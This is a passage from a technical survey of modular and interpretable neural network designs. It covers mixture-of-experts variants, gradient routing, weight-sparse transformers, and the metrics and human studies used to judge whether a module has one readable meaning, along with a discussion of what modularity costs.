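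Park and colleagues also deleted experts. They assigned an expert to a school subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy on chemistry questions by 5.5 percentage points, while accuracy in other subjects rarely changed by more than two points. This drop is large because Monet models of this size score about 35% on the test, and guessing gives 25%. But removing the law experts lowered accuracy on law questions by only 0.8 points, so most of the model's information about law was probably elsewhere.

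The results for programming languages were clearer. In a version trained on code, removing the Python experts cut the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. Removing the JavaScript experts cut the share by 9.1 points in JavaScript and by an average of 1.4 points in the other languages.

Monet was slightly less accurate than an ordinary model. Averaged over eight language tests, the better Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 47.8%, compared with 48.4% for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters and the same training set-up. At about four billion parameters, the scores were 51.1% and 52.0%.

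However, the pairing scheme limits how separate the experts can be. Suppose a token needs two experts, one made from input half 3 and output half 7, and the other from input half 5 and output half 9. If the router gives each of these four halves a weight of 0.5, all four possible pairs get a weight of 0.25, including two that the token doesn't need. Monet has several routers per layer, which can reduce the problem by dividing the choices between them. The experts also share weights, so an engineer can switch off a single expert but can't retrain it without affecting others. Retraining one input half changes all 512 experts that contain it.

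### Sparse units inside the experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts small and tried to make the units inside them interpretable. They point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide MLP block in which the router sets most units to zero. For example, eight experts of 2,048 units each form a block of 16,384 units, and at most 4,096 units are active if the router picks two experts. They think a wide layer has room to give each concept its own unit, and that keeping few units active reduces interference between concepts.

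When the router selects an ordinary expert, nearly all of its units are active. MoE-X instead uses ReLU units, which output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. This reduced the average number of active units from about 4,091 to about 166.

MoE-X's router also prefers experts that will have few active units. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. It treats each expert's weights as random draws from bell curves, which means that the sums entering the expert's units also follow a bell curve, with some mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The expected share of active units is then

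$$P(\text{active}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If $\mu$ is zero, half of the expert's 2,048 units should be active. If $\mu$ is one spread below zero, only 16% should be, or about 325 units, so the router would prefer this expert.

Yang and colleagues tested readability by training small models on chess games written as text. The text lists only the moves, but a program can work out the board position from them and compare it with the model's units. The coverage score measures how well the best single unit identifies each of many facts about the board, averaged over those facts. The reconstruction score measures how well the units together recover the whole position.

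| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense model (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, input and output halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, lengthwise halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with MoE-X's router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| The same with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

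The ordinary mixture of experts achieves almost all of the gain in coverage. ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction, and the new router contributes little. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so sparse activity doesn't make units more readable in every design.

Yang and colleagues matched the two models on the number of weights in use at any one time, but the mixture of experts has four times as many units as the dense model. Since coverage uses the best unit for each fact, some of the gain may come from having more units to choose from.

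Monet scored below even the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that its pairing scheme is the cause, because experts can't act independently when the router scores their halves separately. The test may also be somewhat unfair to Monet, because it is based on whether the activity of units is meaningful, whereas Park and colleagues looked for meaning in the router's choice of experts.

MoE-X predicted ordinary text better than GPT-2, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.42 compared with 22.83. But the comparison isn't fair, because MoE-X used 180 million weights per token and GPT-2 only 124 million. An ordinary mixture of experts the same size as MoE-X did better than both, at 18.36, which suggests that the changes made for readability reduced accuracy somewhat.

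Later work supports the claim that a mixture-of-experts design makes single units easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares probes for detecting a concept from a model's units. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe that used a single unit often did nearly as well as one that used many, while in dense models the single-unit probes did much worse. The usual limit of probes (Section 6) applies here.

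### When the router uses only a few modules

A router that learns which modules to use can suffer module collapse. Suppose one of four modules responds slightly more strongly than the others early in training. The router sends it more pictures, so it gets more training and becomes more useful, and the router then sends it even more. If it ends up with all the pictures, the layer has only a quarter of its intended capacity.

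Researchers can detect this with the effective number of modules, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the modules' shares of the pictures. Four modules with 25% each give an effective number of 4. If one module gets 97% and the others 1% each, the number is about 1.2.

Equal use doesn't guarantee specialisation, because all the modules can learn the same thing. A router that sent each picture to a random module would use all four equally, but every module would have to learn to recognise everything.

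Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They worked with image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to generative models.

In their main experiment, they divide a layer of 512 units into four modules. For each picture, the program measures the overall strength of each module's activations, keeps the strongest module and sets the others to zero. No separate router is necessary. Training adds this loss to the usual classification loss:

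$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_i)\big) - H(\bar q)$$

The program converts the activation strengths for picture $x_i$ into shares $q(x_i)$ that add up to 1, and $\bar q$ is the average of these shares over a batch of $B$ pictures. Entropy is zero when one module's share is 1 and highest when all shares are equal.

With two modules, the loss is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 when half the pictures go entirely to one module and half entirely to the other. It is 0 − 0 = 0 when every picture goes to the same module, and 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 when every picture is split evenly between the two. Training therefore favours clear choices that differ between pictures. But a clear assignment made at random also gives −0.69, so this loss can't make the modules meaningful. Their meaning has to come from the classification loss, which uses class labels but no labels for the modules themselves.

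The modular network classified photographs from 100 classes with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between a photograph's class and its module was 0.65 out of a possible 1.39, versus 0.04 in an ordinary network divided into arbitrary quarters. Related classes shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance, and some modules responded mainly to dogs or to vehicles.

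Modules need to be active alone during training to work alone later. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same routing loss but with all modules active. Its modules still became associated with particular classes, but they relied on one another, so the network did not work reliably with only the strongest module active. Modules trained to work alone can interfere with each other when they are all active. A network with two divided layers scored 59.4% with one active module per layer and 36.2% with all of them active.

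Mutual information may exaggerate how specialised the modules are. When Rossigneux and Haroun deleted a module from the middle hidden layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the module's own classes and 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0 points. Deleting arbitrary quarters of an ordinary network gave almost the same gap, 10.6 points. The modules were clearly more specialised only in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points for the modules and 6.8 points for the ordinary network.

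Their larger goal is to find chains of modules that carry out a computation across a whole network. They divided at most three layers, which they acknowledge is too few to claim this.

### Separate wiring without separate roles

Designers can also separate modules by penalising the connections between them. One measure of this separation, clusterability, is the share of the total squared weight that lies on connections within modules. If the squared weights add up to 18 within modules and 2 between them, clusterability is 0.9. *Studying cross-cluster modularity in neural networks* (Golechha et al., 2025) adds such a measure to the training loss, which pushes the weights between modules towards zero.

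According to Rossigneux and Haroun, the wiring penalty produced separate groups, but these did not reliably specialise more than the groups in ordinary networks. Their comparison, which again used classifiers, mostly supports this. The mutual information between class and module was 0.05 with the penalty, only slightly above the ordinary network's 0.04. The penalty lowered accuracy on these photographs by about one percentage point, to 57.7%, but did not measurably lower it on a set of smaller pictures.

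In the deletion test, the middle layer of the network with the wiring penalty had a gap of 21.9 points, twice the gap in the network with competing modules. But one of that layer's four modules was the strongest for 69 of the 100 classes, and in the next layer one module was the strongest for 86. The penalty therefore produced modules that matter more to some classes than to others, without dividing the classes into meaningful groups.

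This isn't surprising, because the penalty measures only connections. Two groups of units with no connections between them could each learn to recognise both cubes and balls, so neither group would have a role of its own.

Other evidence suggests that a modular architecture doesn't by itself give modules distinct roles. Park and colleagues tested OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts language model, for specialised experts and found none in any school subject. An expert could still specialise in something like punctuation, which this test wouldn't detect. Rossigneux and Haroun cite Béna and Goodman (2025), who found in small controlled networks that separate structure isn't enough to produce specialisation, which can depend on how limited the network's resources are. Together with the chess results, this suggests that a mixture-of-experts design can make single units easier to interpret even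 when whole experts have no clear topic.

### Choosing which data can change which part

Designers who want a module to have a particular role can control which data train it. Ordinary training runs an example through the network, then works backwards to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These values are called gradients, and training uses them to adjust the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply a mask to the gradients that depends on the example. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the activations $a$ with

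$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same values as $a$ but blocks gradients. Since $m$ and $1-m$ add up to 1, the activations themselves don't change.

Suppose a network predicts a cube's brightness by adding the values of two units, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true brightness is 1. Ordinary training would adjust the weights feeding both units. If the mask for cubes is (1, 0), training adjusts only the weights feeding the first unit, although both units still contribute to the prediction.

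Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a 32-number code and reconstructs them. The autoencoder has a latent representation and a decoder, but it doesn't generate new digits. They used pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to train only the top 16 numbers of the code, and pictures of 5 to 9 to train only the bottom 16. One decoder reconstructed every digit from the whole code.

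To check the split, Cloud and colleagues trained an extra decoder on each half without letting it affect the code. The bottom half's decoder could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every picture of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The bottom half therefore seems to contain almost no information about those digits. This is a stricter test than checking whether the main decoder uses the information, because the extra decoder would also learn to use leaked information that the main one doesn't use.

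An autoencoder trained on half of the digits can also reconstruct the other half quite well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Cloud and colleagues therefore needed a heavy penalty on the size of the numbers in the code to get a clean split, which they call "unnatural". With other settings, the extra decoder still did worse on the wrong digits, but the difference was less visible. The split also leaves each half as an unlabelled code of 16 numbers, in which properties such as slant and thickness can be mixed in any way.

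Gradient routing can also be applied across many layers. In a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted the gradients from the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a value to that dimension made the model write about California.

The same number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida, although the program had not routed them there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a part of the network has learned something about California, it also helps to predict related words, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. Absorption is useful when the labels are incomplete, but it makes the name less accurate, because someone who knew the number only as "California" would not expect it to affect Texas.

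Absorption may explain why gradient routing worked better than separate experts in a test with children's stories. The aim was to put everything about forests into one part of a small language model and then delete that part. When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining without the labelled ones did. A design with one expert for forest stories and another for everything else failed unless every forest story had a label, because the unlabelled ones trained the other expert. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so when it was applied to more data.

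The separation was less clean in a larger model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text, but also by 1.9 on ordinary educational text. They then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples, which left the loss 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The units did hold information that the model used for virology text in particular, but before the retraining it relied on them for ordinary text too.

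The method also needs someone to choose the data, the parts and the masks, and the results are sensitive to those choices. Rossigneux and Haroun present their competing modules as a way to avoid these choices, but someone must still examine the modules to name them.

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, March 2026) proposes handling each kind of data in a separate part of the system. Images, sound and language would have their own encoders and exchange information in a shared space, with feedback from later parts to earlier ones. Luthra didn't build this system. In the paper's only experiment, Luthra trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of an existing language model, Mistral-7B, for 200 prompts about vision, language, both, or reasoning. One version used a single autoencoder with 1,024 features for all the prompts, and the other used a separate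 autoencoder with 256 features for each subject.

With separate autoencoders, prompts on the same subject shared more of their active features. Their average overlap (the number of features active for both prompts divided by the number active for either) rose from 55.7% to 71.1%. But separate autoencoders have fewer features to choose from, which alone can increase overlap. Luthra writes that the gain also holds at equal capacity but, according to the appendix, didn't measure overlap in the single autoencoder with 256 features. Only 6.2% of features were exclusive to one subject, compared with about 5% when Luthra assigned prompts at random.

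Luthra warns that the experiment tests only the factorisation of latent features, not the encoders, routing or feedback. The experiment also left Mistral-7B's weights unchanged, so it provides little evidence about training a model to be modular.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gradient routing determines where a model learns something but not how that part works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which a person can follow from layer to layer.

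To explain how a model does a particular task, another program searches for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that can still do it. The program holds all the other units at their average values so that they can't carry information about the example. At similar prediction error, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense ones.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one unit detects the opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark. This small circuit worked without the rest of the model, and deleting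 its few connections made the model fail at the task.

This is a faithful explanation of a complete computation, from the input token to the output, which none of the experts or modules above provides. However, Gao and colleagues fully explained only a few simple tasks this way, and could only partly explain harder ones, such as tracking a variable's type. The designers also don't choose what the units mean, so researchers still have to find and name each circuit after training.

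Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, far more than Monet or MoE-X needs. Gao and colleagues did not find a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate activations between the two. Changing a readable unit in the sparse model can then change the behaviour of the dense model, though they describe these results as preliminary.

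## How is it tested that a module has one meaning people can read?

In Section 7, one expert in Park and colleagues' language model was labeled "Bay Areas" but responded mostly to the word "Water", so it was fairly specialized but mislabeled.

A designer who claims that a latent variable means "hue" needs evidence that the variable responds only to the object's hue and that changing it changes only the hue. The designer also has to show that "hue" is the right name and that using the variable helps people understand the model or predict its behavior. A variable can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. The best-known scores measure only whether a variable responds to one factor.

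### Does the variable respond to one factor?

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, change one group of input features at a time and record how far each latent dimension moves. For each dimension, they convert the responses into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy of those shares. The entropy is zero if only one group moves the dimension, and $\log G$ if all $G$ groups move it equally. Their modularity score is

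$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{H(R_d)}{\log G}$$

where $D$ is the number of latent dimensions, $R_d$ is the list of shares for dimension $d$ and $H$ is the entropy.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and two latent dimensions. One dimension responds only to A, so its shares are (1, 0) and its entropy is 0. The other responds equally to both, so its shares are (0.5, 0.5) and its entropy is $\log 2$, which becomes 1 after dividing by $\log G$. The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, so $M$ is 0.5.

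This formula gives equal weight to a dimension that hardly moves and one that moves a lot. Another of the study's scores, feature-group disentanglement, weights each dimension by its total response. If the selective dimension moves nine times as much as the mixed one, this score is 0.9 while $M$ stays at 0.5. The DCI score (Section 3) uses a similar weighted average, but its shares measure how much each latent variable helps to predict each true factor.

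The mutual information gap starts instead from the factor and finds the two latent variables that carry the most information about it. It subtracts the smaller amount from the larger and divides by the factor's entropy. If an object is equally likely to be red or blue, its colour has an entropy of one bit. If the best variable carries 0.9 bits about the colour and the next best 0.2, the gap is 0.7. The SAP score also compares the two best variables, but by how well each predicts the factor on its own.

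These scores can disagree completely about the same model. If two variables together track a position on the hue circle and respond only to hue, both get the highest modularity score. But if they carry equal amounts of information about hue, the mutual information gap is zero. Conversely, a single variable with six possible values could store both an object's shape (cube, ball or cone) and its colour (red or blue). If no other variable carries information about either factor, the gap is 1 for both, even though the variable mixes them.

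A variable can get a perfect score even if people can't read it. Suppose a variable stores only the object's size, but in a scrambled order, with 0.1 meaning large, 0.2 tiny and 0.3 medium. The scrambling doesn't change how much information the variable carries, so the mutual information gap stays the same, but nobody could use the variable to control size. The modularity score also depends on how researchers group the features. If they put the object's hue and the background's brightness in one group, a variable that mixes those two properties gets a perfect score.

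Roy and colleagues tested how much the grouping matters by randomly shuffling features between groups. Across 75 models, modularity averaged 0.099 with the meaningful groups and 0.080 with the random ones, and feature-group disentanglement averaged 0.138 and 0.097. The meaningful groups scored higher on every dataset, which is some evidence of real structure. But random groups still produced about four fifths of the modularity score, so a value such as 0.1 is hard to interpret without the random baseline.

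### Does changing the variable change only that factor?

A variable that responds to only one factor in the encoder can still change two factors in the output. Suppose the encoder stores an object's size $s$ in $z_1$ and the sum of its size and colour, $s + c$, in $z_2$. This is the earlier example with a score of 0.5, because $z_1$ responds only to size and $z_2$ responds equally to both. To draw the object, the decoder computes the colour as $c = z_2 - z_1$. Raising $z_1$ by 1 raises the size by 1 but also lowers the colour value by 1, whereas raising $z_2$ changes only the colour. So $z_1$ is worse than $z_2$ for changing one factor at a time, although a researcher who looked only at the encoder would expect it to be better.

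To test what a latent variable means, a researcher has to change it to other realistic values and look at the output. Roy and colleagues measure "causal effect strength" by moving one latent dimension through 51 values while holding the others still, and averaging the absolute change in the output. An earlier version of the method moved every dimension from −3 to 3. If a dimension normally has a spread of 0.1, a value of 3 is 30 times that spread from the centre, far outside anything the decoder received in training. The new version covers three times the spread in each direction, which here is −0.3 to 0.3. If the decoder is roughly linear, the old range exaggerates this dimension's effect tenfold. Besserve and colleagues' hybridisation (Section 2) deals with the same problem by copying values from other generated pictures.

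The study used the new measure to check whether findings about image models carry over to tables of data. It trained five kinds of variational autoencoder on each of five datasets, with three runs for each combination. Four datasets were tables of census records, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine quality. The fifth was dSprites, the set of simple flat shapes. Every model had ten latent dimensions. In the table, "effect" is causal effect strength, and the last three designs penalise dependence between latent variables in different ways.

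| Design | Effect, tables | Effect, images | Modularity, tables | Modularity, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.043 | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.087 |
| Beta-TC-VAE | 0.088 | 0.124 | 0.096 | 0.144 |
| FactorVAE | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| Average | 0.113 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.125 |

According to the paper's subtitle, image-domain interpretability "fails" on tabular data, and its abstract reports about 50% lower modularity there. But the averages differ by only 26%, and the beta-VAE scores higher on tabular data than on images. More importantly, the image models' score of 0.125 is already low on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were hardly modular by this measure.

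The beta-VAE's failure on tables is much clearer. On the census records, changing any of its latent dimensions did almost nothing to the output, with an average effect of 0.0003 compared with 0.078 for the ordinary model. Its reconstruction error was also twice the ordinary model's. On dSprites, its effect was only about a fifth lower than the ordinary model's, and the error was nearly the same. The penalty described in Section 1 can explain this, since with $\beta$ set to 4, few latent dimensions seem to have improved reconstruction of the tables enough to offset the penalty. The study tested no other value of $\beta$, so a milder penalty might have worked.

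The modularity score did not reflect this failure. The beta-VAE had the highest modularity of the five designs on tables, although its latent variables had the least effect. Roy and colleagues think the few dimensions still in use took on narrow roles. The score may also be high because its formula ignores the size of a response, so even an almost inactive dimension can count as selective.

Causal effect strength measures how much the output changes, not which factor changes. It is also closely correlated with reconstruction quality, with a correlation of −0.886 between effect and error across the 75 models. The study's specificity score is the most relevant measure, because it is meant to be high when a dimension affects only a few output features. Averaged over the five designs, it was 0.047 on tables and 0.042 on images. The tabular models therefore did no worse than the image models,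 although tables of 11 to about 100 columns are hard to compare with images of 4,096 pixels.

The groups also differ between the two kinds of data. For tables, the researchers grouped features by meaning, such as demographics or education. For dSprites, they assigned each pixel to the factor that affects it most. Raising the values of the "position" pixels doesn't move the shape, so the image scores measure responses to patches of pixels rather than to the factors themselves. The researchers explain the lower modularity on tables by noting that age, education and occupation are correlated in census records, while the factors in dSprites are independent by design.

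The study used only one simple image dataset, so it can't establish a general difference between images and tables. But a setting that was harmless on dSprites disabled nearly all the latent variables on the census records, which is a good reason to repeat these tests on each new kind of data.

### Is the label right?

Neither kind of test checks whether a module's name fits it. This matters a great deal for Steerling-8B (Section 6), because its concepts were named by a language model, which can give a fluent name to passages that have nothing in common. Madsen and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the names in two phases.

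For each concept, a program first listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. It ranked them by their lift:

$$\mathrm{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

Here $P(w \mid c)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in passages labelled with concept $c$, and $P(w)$ is its frequency in all passages. If "polyhedron" makes up 0.1% of the words in passages about solid geometry and 0.0005% of all words, its lift is 200. A word such as "the" has a lift of about 1. The program left out very rare words because they could have a high lift by chance.

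In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts spread across subject areas. They wrote a name for each list they received and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.52. People recognised a concept in 55% of cases, found 27% borderline and judged 17% incoherent. For about half of the concepts, everyone agreed on whether the list was coherent.

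In the second phase, eight people rated how well several candidate names fitted a list, without knowing where the names came from. The candidates included the language model's label, names that participants had written in the first phase, and the labels of two other concepts as distractors. One distractor came from a nearby place in a library classification, and the other had a similar label according to a text-comparison model. Nobody rated a name they had written.

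| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model's label | 3.98 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 |
| Label of a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 |

Raters gave the language model's label a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for the names written by people. The low scores for the distractors matter more, because they show that the raters weren't approving every plausible phrase. The language model's lead over the human names was also larger for coherent lists than for incoherent ones, about 0.5 points compared with 0.2. This suggests that its lead came at least partly from how well its labels fit the words, since attractive wording alone would probably help about equally with both kinds of list.

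The second phase covered 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of those in the library, and Madsen and colleagues say that it doesn't validate every concept. It also tested only the library. The word lists came from passages that a separate network had labelled, so the results don't depend on Steerling.

Guide Labs checks concept names against the model using the alignment score from Section 6, in which a judge model rates how well a concept's name fits the tokens its vector favours. A score of 3 out of 5 means some tokens fit but many are off topic. Steerling averaged 3.81 after instruction training, barely higher than the 3.77 before it.

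The judge is the same Mistral model that wrote most of the names, so it may accept the same loose associations that led it to choose a name. The judge is also instructed to be lenient and count abbreviations, word fragments and proper nouns as relevant, so that "Penguin", for example, counts towards "academic publishers". The human study included distractors to show what a poor match scores. The alignment score would be easier to interpret if the judge also rated each list of tokens against the name of a neighbouring concept.

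The human study shows that people can match names to lists of words, and Madsen and colleagues argue that it supports using a judge model. But those words came from labelled text, while the judge is given tokens taken from the model's vectors, so the study didn't test whether people would agree with the judge about those tokens. Even a good match shows only how the concept's vector affects the words it changes most, so it can miss leakage in the concept's activation (Section 6).

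### Do people understand the model better because of it?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people the latent variables and a job to do with them. The program draws two latent vectors, $z$ and $z'$, and shows the pictures that the generator $g$ makes from them. The person has one slider for each number in $z$ and moves the sliders until the first picture is close enough to the second:

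$$d\big(g(z), g(z')\big) \le \epsilon$$

The distance $d$ is the share of pixels lit in either picture that are not lit in both. For dSprites, the pictures must agree by at least 90%. If each shape has 100 pixels and 95 of them overlap, the pictures share 95 of 105 lit pixels, so they agree by 90.5% and pass. If only 90 overlap, the agreement is 82% and the person has to keep trying. After 30 seconds, they may skip the question.

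The researchers compared three kinds of model on dSprites and on "Sinelines", a set of curves that each combine a straight line and a wave. They tested a variational autoencoder, an ordinary autoencoder with no penalty on its latent variables, and a "ground-truth" model whose latent variables were the true factors, such as size and rotation. Every model had five sliders. Fifteen paid online workers tried all three models on each dataset and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

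| Data and model | DCI | Mutual information gap | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, variational | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, variational | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

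On both datasets, people found the models with higher disentanglement scores easier to use. This is evidence that the scores track something people care about, but only loosely. Even with perfect disentanglement, people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions. The two variational autoencoders have the same DCI score, yet people found one almost as hard as the plain autoencoder and the other about as easy as the ground-truth model. Comments from a small think-aloud study suggest why. On dSprites, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, so a person had to combine them to move it straight up. On Sinelines, one slider controlled the slope and another moved the whole curve up or down.

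Test results depend on the task as well as the model. In a simpler test, people saw a picture and example pictures for one latent variable, and guessed whether that variable was low, medium or high. This test didn't reliably separate the models. In one version on Sinelines, people answered 81% of the questions correctly for the autoencoder, whose variables are tangled, and only 65% for the ground-truth model, so a designer could have concluded that the autoencoder was more readable. People could often match pictures by eye without thinking about what the variable meant. Some questions about true factors were also nearly impossible, because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as one that hasn't been shifted.

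Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the true factors behind these images, so DCI and the mutual information gap can't be calculated. When the models had five latent variables, people solved 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the variational autoencoder and 62% for the beta-TC-VAE. The best result, 73%, came from a version of the beta-TC-VAE that had learned from digit labels and had a separate switch for the digit. All ten people in a second think-aloud study commented on that switch. It was the only part whose meaning a human had chosen, and it probably accounts for much of the advantage.

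When the number of latent variables rose to ten, the labelled model's result stayed about the same, at 71%, and the autoencoder's fell slightly to 35%. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers left out workers who solved no questions and kept only 42% of those who tried the ten-variable autoencoder, compared with 88% for the labelled model.

People might also solve more questions by moving sliders at random until the pictures match, without understanding what the sliders do. This is easier if the model can produce only a few kinds of picture. The beta-TC-VAE reconstructed digits less accurately than the autoencoder, which suggests a smaller range of pictures. But people did better with the labelled model than with the beta-TC-VAE, even though the labelled model reconstructed digits more accurately. The ground-truth model for Sinelines had no reconstruction error and was the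 easiest of its group.

In the think-aloud sessions, people using the labelled model often knew which slider to move and in which direction. With the autoencoder, most gave up looking for meanings and moved one slider at a time while watching the agreement score. One participant found this so mindless that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it. People independently gave similar names, such as "rotate" and "skew", to some of the labelled model's sliders, but on average only a fifth of them could name a given slider of the autoencoder. Another participant understood what certain sliders did but found that "there's not an agreed upon word" for it, so a variable can be usable without having a name.

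The slider task tests whether people can learn what each latent variable does to the picture, but not whether they can predict the effect in advance, because the picture updates as they move the slider. A stricter version would have them choose the resulting picture before they see it. The task also doesn't test whether people understand the network. On dSprites, one participant worked out all five of the ground-truth model's sliders during the first question without knowing anything about the layers of its decoder, a multilayer convolutional network.

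All of these generators were small, and the task doesn't transfer easily to the diffusion models that have since replaced them, which have no short list of numbers to put on sliders. Ross and colleagues doubt that anyone could work with a hundred latent variables at once, unless only a few matter at a time. Steerling uses at most 32 of its named concepts at each position, so a similar experiment might be possible there. People could see the active concepts, predict how the text would change if one were switched off, and compare their predictions with the model's output.

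## What does a modular design cost or gain against a monolithic one?

The tests in Section 8 measure how readable a model is, but not how that readability affects its performance. A model split into parts may produce worse pictures or text than a monolithic model trained with the same data and computation. But the parts may also be easier to learn, in which case the modular model needs less data. There are sound arguments for both outcomes, each of which depends on different conditions.

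### Fewer solutions and less sharing

Training searches a set of possible models for the one with the lowest loss. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be everything a network could learn to compute, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the solutions in which every part keeps to its assigned role. Since $\mathcal{M}$ lies inside $\mathcal{F}$,

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{M}} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)$$

The best modular model can't beat the best monolithic one, and it does worse whenever the best solution mixes the parts. A shadow, for example, depends on both the object and the background, so a model that draws the two separately will get the shadow wrong.

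This argument assumes unlimited data and perfect training. When data are scarce, $\mathcal{F}$ also contains many models that fit the training pictures but fail on new ones. A constraint that rules those models out can help.

Separate parts also can't share computation, so a network for objects and a network for backgrounds must each learn what an edge looks like. Soiffer and colleagues (Section 4) saw a disadvantage of this kind when separately trained diffusion models learned less accurate scores than one network trained on all the conditions. Among the methods in Section 7, penalising connections lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while sparse weights required 100 to 1,000 times the computation.

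The beta-VAE, from 2017, gives a cost that we can calculate. Suppose the data are a single number that follows a bell curve with variance $v$, and the decoder's noise has variance 1. To reconstruct the number with an average squared error of $D$, the latent variable must carry at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v/D)$ of information, and the penalty charges $\beta$ for each unit. Training therefore minimises

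$$\tfrac{1}{2} D + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \ln\frac{v}{D}$$

The minimum is at $D = \beta$ when $\beta$ is below $v$. If $\beta$ is larger than $v$, using the variable would increase the loss, so the model stops using it and the error is $v$.

If an object's brightness has variance 10 and the background's has variance 3, the total error is 2 when $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 4, the error is 4 + 3 = 7, and the model has stopped encoding the background. The damage depends on the data, as in Roy and colleagues' comparison of census records with simple shapes (Section 8). Later autoencoders such as the beta-TC-VAE put the extra penalty only on dependence between the latent variables. Most image generators are now diffusion models, which don't have this penalty.

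### Four small distributions or one large one

Du and Kaelbling argue that a modular design can learn from fewer examples. If four variables can each take $K$ values, learning the distribution of one variable takes a number of examples proportional to $K$, but learning all four jointly takes a number proportional to $K^4$. With ten values each, the joint distribution has 10,000 probabilities. If the variables are independent, all 10,000 can be computed from four lists of ten probabilities.

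How much dependence can the separate model tolerate? A standard approximation for large samples is that each freely adjustable probability adds $1/(2n)$ to the expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This gives

$$\text{joint} \approx \frac{K^4 - 1}{2n}, \qquad \text{separate} \approx T + \frac{4(K-1)}{2n}$$

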